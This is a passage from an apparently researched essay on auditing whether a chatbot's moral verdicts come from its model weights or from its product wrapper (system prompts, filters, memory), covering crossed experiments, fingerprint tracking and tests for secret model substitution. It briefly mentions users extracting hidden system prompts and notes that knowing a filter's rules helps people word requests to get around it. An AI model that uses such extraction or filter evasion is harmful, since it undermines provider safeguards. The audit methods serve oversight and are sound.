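The rate is 80% for one product and 30% for the other. Putting model B into wrapper 1 lowers the rate from 80% to 70%, and then moving B to wrapper 2 lowers it to 30%. The model therefore accounts for 10 of the 50 points and the wrapper for 40, and changing the wrapper first gives the same split. The public sees only the rates for the two products, so it might wrongly conclude that B is a far less utilitarian model.

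Now suppose that B's rates are 30% and 70% instead.

| | Wrapper 1 | Wrapper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 30% | 70% |

A exceeds B by 50 points under wrapper 1 and trails it by 30 under wrapper 2. Averaged over the wrappers, A is still 10 points ahead, exactly as before, but nobody who used either wrapper would see a 10-point lead. No single "model effect" describes this result. Statisticians call the pattern an interaction and measure it as the difference between the two gaps:

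interaction = (A1 − B1) − (A2 − B2)

It is zero in the first table and 80 points in the second. The two products would also look similar, at 80% and 70%, even though both the models and the wrappers matter a great deal.

Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring an average difference. With 100 replies in each of the four cells, the margin of error is about 9 points for the average difference between the models and about 18 for the interaction. With 1,000 replies per cell, the margins fall to about 3 and 6.

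### A crossed experiment on political questions

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) uses a design of this kind with seven companies' models and 13 system prompts. Twelve prompts described a political persona, such as a hardline social authoritarian, and the thirteenth was a neutral baseline. Each model answered 70 questions ten times under each prompt, giving 63,700 responses. On the economic scale, the system prompt explained 88% of the variance in the scores, the model 2.5% and the interaction between them 8%. On the scale from progressive to traditional, the figures were 93%, 0.7% and 5%.

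The choice of model can still matter. The researchers chose prompts that span the political range, and they acknowledge that this partly guarantees the large share of variance explained by prompts. They also cite a study that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that study, the model explained more than 90% of the variance.

In the first table above, for example, the wrapper explains 94% of the variance and the model 6%. If wrapper 2 were milder and produced rates of 75% and 65%, the model would explain 80%, although A would still lead B by 10 points. The share of variance therefore depends heavily on which wrappers the researcher picked. Percentage-point differences, reported separately for each wrapper, are easier to apply to a real product.

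### The procedure

The first step is to use the same checkpoint throughout. With open weights, a researcher can download a file, record its hash (a short code computed from the contents, which changes if the file does) and run the same model years later. An API customer can only request a dated version and record the date, the settings and any identifying code returned with the reply. For a chat product, only the company can say which checkpoint produced a reply.

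Next, the researcher tests every model with every wrapper. If the wrappers differ only in their system prompts, any API that accepts a system prompt is enough. A useful set of prompts includes an empty one, the best available copy of each product's prompt, and an instruction that favours the answer the model doesn't normally give. The researcher should send the requests in random order, so that a change on the company's servers affects all the combinations and not just the last one tested.

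Filters, routing and memory are harder to combine with different models. With open weights, a researcher can build versions of these layers and switch them on and off, but only the company that runs a product can do this inside it. No outsider can put Claude's weights behind ChatGPT's filters, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have to cooperate to complete the table for those two products.

The third step, varying the wording, requires only API access. Every combination should be tested with the same wordings, chosen in advance. If A leads B under nearly all of them, the difference is much more general than one found with a single famous prompt.

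A researcher can also repeat the test over several days with only an API. Testing two models in two wrappers with ten wordings, 20 times a day for five days, takes 4,000 requests, or 1,000 for each cell of the table. A local copy of an open model is a good control because its weights and wrapper stay the same. If its results hold steady while the API's results shift, the researcher's prompts and scoring are probably not the cause.

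The researcher then counts non-answers separately, because they can change the interpretation. Model A's "yes" rate fell from 80% to 40% under wrapper 2. If the other 60 replies in every 100 were all "no", the wrapper reversed many verdicts. If they were 10 "no" replies and 50 refusals, 80% of A's "yes" or "no" replies were still "yes", as under wrapper 1, so the wrapper may only have made A refuse more often. Bućan and colleagues logged refusals, empty replies and technical errors separately instead of scoring them as neutral, but then left them out of the averages. A study of moral verdicts should report the rate of non-answers as one of its findings.

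Comparing the results with the live interface is worthwhile only after these tests. Wang and colleagues started each trial in a fresh browser profile, so that no cookies or earlier chats carried over, and reduced the replies to plain text before scoring them. If the product matches only one cell of the table, the researcher has a plausible account of how the product works, but not proof, since a different checkpoint with a different prompt could give the same rates. Confirming the account requires the company's help.

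### Codes that the API returns

The code that Himmelreich did not record is OpenAI's system fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether it identifies a stable set-up. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names, using the same settings and account, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different values, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. For every name, the most common value appeared in less than a fifth of the replies.

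The dated names therefore don't refer to one fixed set-up. The fingerprints are still somewhat informative. The undated name GPT-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprint values with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the undated name pointed to that version. But OpenAI doesn't explain precisely what a value covers. A new value could mean different hardware, and a change to a filter might not produce one.

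Himmelreich's second session fell within the period of this study. Had he recorded the fingerprints, he would probably have seen many values on both days, which alone would not have explained the drop. But he could have compared the "yes" rates of replies with different fingerprints on the same day, and a large difference would have pointed to the servers. Future researchers may not have this option, because OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint field and left it out of its newer API.

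### Statistical tests of identity

A researcher can also ask whether two endpoints (the addresses to which API requests go) produce the same distribution of text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from a reference P and from the endpoint under test, Q. They then compare how similar the replies are within each sample and between the two:

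distance = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 × S(P, Q)

S is the average similarity of two replies to the same prompt. For longer replies, the test counts the positions at which both have the same character. For one-word answers, we can score a match as 1 and a mismatch as 0. If P says "yes" 80% of the time and Q 40%, the distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. The distance is zero if both say "yes" equally often. To check whether chance could produce a given distance, the researcher can shuffle the replies between the samples many times and count how often the shuffled samples are at least as far apart.

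In simulations with an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected a compressed or watermarked model 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

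The test shows that two distributions differ, but not why. Compression, a watermark, a wrongly implemented temperature setting or a hidden prompt could each cause the difference. The test also needs a reference, and for a closed model such as Claude, the only one outsiders have is an earlier sample from the company. The test can therefore detect a change but can't establish which model was originally in use.

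Passing the test is weak evidence too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the samples tested. Two endpoints might continue Wikipedia paragraphs identically while one filters questions about killing. Researchers studying dilemmas should therefore include some among the prompts.

Frequent checks can be much cheaper if the API reveals the probabilities behind its replies. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly requests for a single piece of text to 189 endpoints over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, on endpoints from seven of the ten providers. They put the cost of their method at 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. One provider, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share the details.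 An unexplained change between two sessions of a moral experiment is therefore a realistic worry, even when the API serves an open model.

### Telling a substitute from a new setting

Most of these tests detect changes to the wrapper as well as to the weights. This is a serious drawback for attribution, because a researcher checking whether the weights are the same can detect a difference when the provider has changed only the temperature.

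*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this problem when testing whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each reply from the API would be if that model had written it. A different temperature or default system prompt tends to shift the scores of the whole batch, so the method first finds the temperature that best cancels the shift. It then counts the replies that remain very surprising, and flags the API if there are more than the advertised model produces under a range of ordinary settings.

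With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, it flagged the endpoint at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. The researchers also calibrated two earlier tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, to tolerate the same ordinary settings. Neither then detected any of the 10% substitutions it was tried on.

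The method failed to detect the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with default settings, completely at 10% and almost completely at 25%. A close relative may write text to which the newer model assigns high probability, but it could still answer the footbridge case differently. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

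A researcher who runs open weights locally knows which file produces the answers, but learns little about how somebody else's product uses that file. As Neumann and Singh point out, a company can build hidden layers around an open model as easily as around a closed one. The company may also run a compressed copy, whose weights would not be quite the same.

### Published system prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI company to do this for its chat products, although xAI has also published prompts for Grok. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published system prompts from OpenAI or Google for their leading systems.

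A published prompt lets a researcher test a model with and without the product's instructions, but the model usually receives other input too. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to its API, and the Institute notes Willison's observation that they omit the descriptions of the tools available to the model. xAI's archive had a more serious gap in July 2025, when the company blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on instructions that Willison could not find in its published prompt history.

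The API may add hidden instructions. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API without a system prompt, and it answered correctly. It also gave the correct date when he added an unrelated system prompt. Another user extracted a text of the hidden instructions, which Willison thought was probably accurate, and it also set a default length for answers. A model tested without a system prompt may therefore still be following the company's instructions, and an instruction to be brief could plausibly affect how often it discusses a dilemma without choosing an option.

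Prompts also go out of date quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces several changes to Grok's published instructions within one week of July 2025. xAI deleted a line permitting politically incorrect claims on July 9 and added a similar one on July 12. A researcher who tested Grok on July 10 with a prompt copied two days earlier would have reconstructed an outdated version of the product.

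### Why the text of a prompt is weak evidence

Governments have begun to ask for system prompts. US agencies may require companies that sell them language models to disclose system prompts and the types of output that filters restrict, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). Companies that sign the EU's code must include the system prompt in their reports on a model, according to Chan's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

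*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, Tech Policy Press, 2026) argues that regulators should not treat such prompts as the main evidence that a system is safe. A prompt records what a developer wants the model to do, but its effect varies with the model, the phrasing and the rest of the conversation. A word like "truthful" may not affect a model the way a human reader expects. A regulator who approves the text could end up certifying only the developer's good intentions. A company could also write an acceptable prompt and produce different behavior through fine-tuning.

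Experiments on moral instructions show that an instruction alone doesn't always predict how a model will behave. Given Engel and colleagues' absolute-dignity instruction, a reader would expect GPT-4 to spare the healthy person in the surgeon case, but it never did.

The authors argue against predicting behavior from the prompt's text alone, but they do see value in disclosure. They want companies to document each version of a prompt, why it changed, where the company uses it, and evidence of how reliably it produces the intended behavior, with new tests after every update. For attribution, the most useful part of this documentation would be results from the same checkpoint with and without the prompt, which would fill in one row of the table for a real product.

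### Auditing the layers in between

In *Caught in the Cascade*, Neumann and Singh argue that audits mostly test either the underlying model or the finished application, and rarely examine the memory, instructions, documents and filters between them except one at a time.

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary mental health chatbot. A user writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The memory function adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Because those messages concern work, the chatbot's guidelines call for workplace counselling, and a safety filter then escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model would show that it recognizes distress, and testing the application would show which help it offers, but neither test would reveal that the earlier messages turned a passing complaint into an urgent case.

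If a product's memory contains a note that the user is a nurse, a question about dividing a scarce drug among six patients might trigger a filter for medical advice and be refused, while another user would get an answer to the same question. An auditor whose account has no stored memories would never see the refusal, and one who did see it might attribute it to the model instead of the product.

In the terms of the second table, Neumann and Singh expect large interactions between the layers, but there is little evidence on this. Bućan and colleagues found an interaction larger than the model's own effect but far smaller than the prompt's, though they varied only one layer. Wang and colleagues' mixed results with circulated prompts are at least consistent with interactions between the layers.

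Their case is strongest for individual replies. Statistical comparisons show tendencies, but not why one user got a particular answer. A log of what each layer received and passed on could show that, and normally only the company can keep one for the whole product.

### Cost, secrecy and terms of service

Opening these layers to auditors has drawbacks. Companies say they keep system prompts confidential partly to protect their methods and to make safety rules harder to get around. *Who Controls the Conversation?* accepts that these reasons can be legitimate. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, note that companies commonly justify limits on outside access by citing trade secrecy, privacy and security. Privacy is a particular concern for detailed logs, since they would contain users' conversations.

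The security argument seems stronger for filters than for system prompts. Someone who knew a filter's exact rules could word requests to avoid them, whereas users already extract many system prompts, and Anthropic publishes its own.

Outside researchers find chat products harder to test at scale than APIs. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions in three hours on the chat products, partly to avoid overloading the services and setting off their defences against bots. At that pace, 1,000 answers take about 20 hours. They also warn that the companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of the websites, even for research. Researchers can type questions by hand instead, but their samples will usually be small.

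A company could let auditors check whether a product has changed without revealing its secrets. Camargo proposes a deployment manifest, a list of hashes for the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the other layers. If the hashes were the same before and after a release, an auditor would know that nothing on the list had changed. Secure hardware could sign the manifest to confirm that the listed software is what ran, a technique called attestation.

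Ristea and Mavroudis caution that attestation for large commercial models would require substantial engineering and infrastructure that doesn't yet exist, and that it works only if the company takes part. Attestation also would not show whether a policy is good or which layer caused an answer. Current public records provide much less information than even the manifest would. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the documentation of 13 providers and finds that none fully connects a published safety evaluation to the system that users reach.

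### How much evidence each claim needs

Researchers who lack this access can still publish sound results if they limit their claims. Tech Policy Press's *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* claims only that models analysed policy documents differently when given the same structured task. It says the study can't show whether training, product design, system prompts or ordinary variation caused the differences. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of claim about a moral verdict.

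| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This product said yes" | One complete saved conversation, with the date, the account type and the model selected |
| "This product tends to say yes" | Many fresh chats in the live interface, over several wordings and days, with non-answers counted separately |
| "This configuration tends to say yes" | Many replies from a recorded model version, system prompt and settings, over several wordings and days, with non-answers counted separately |
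| "These weights tend to say yes" | The same evidence for one fixed checkpoint in every kind of wrapper the claim covers; certainty about the checkpoint requires open weights or the company's confirmation |
| "The weights explain the gap between these two products" | Both models tested in both wrappers, with the gap following the model in each, and confirmation from the companies that the products use those weights and wrappers |
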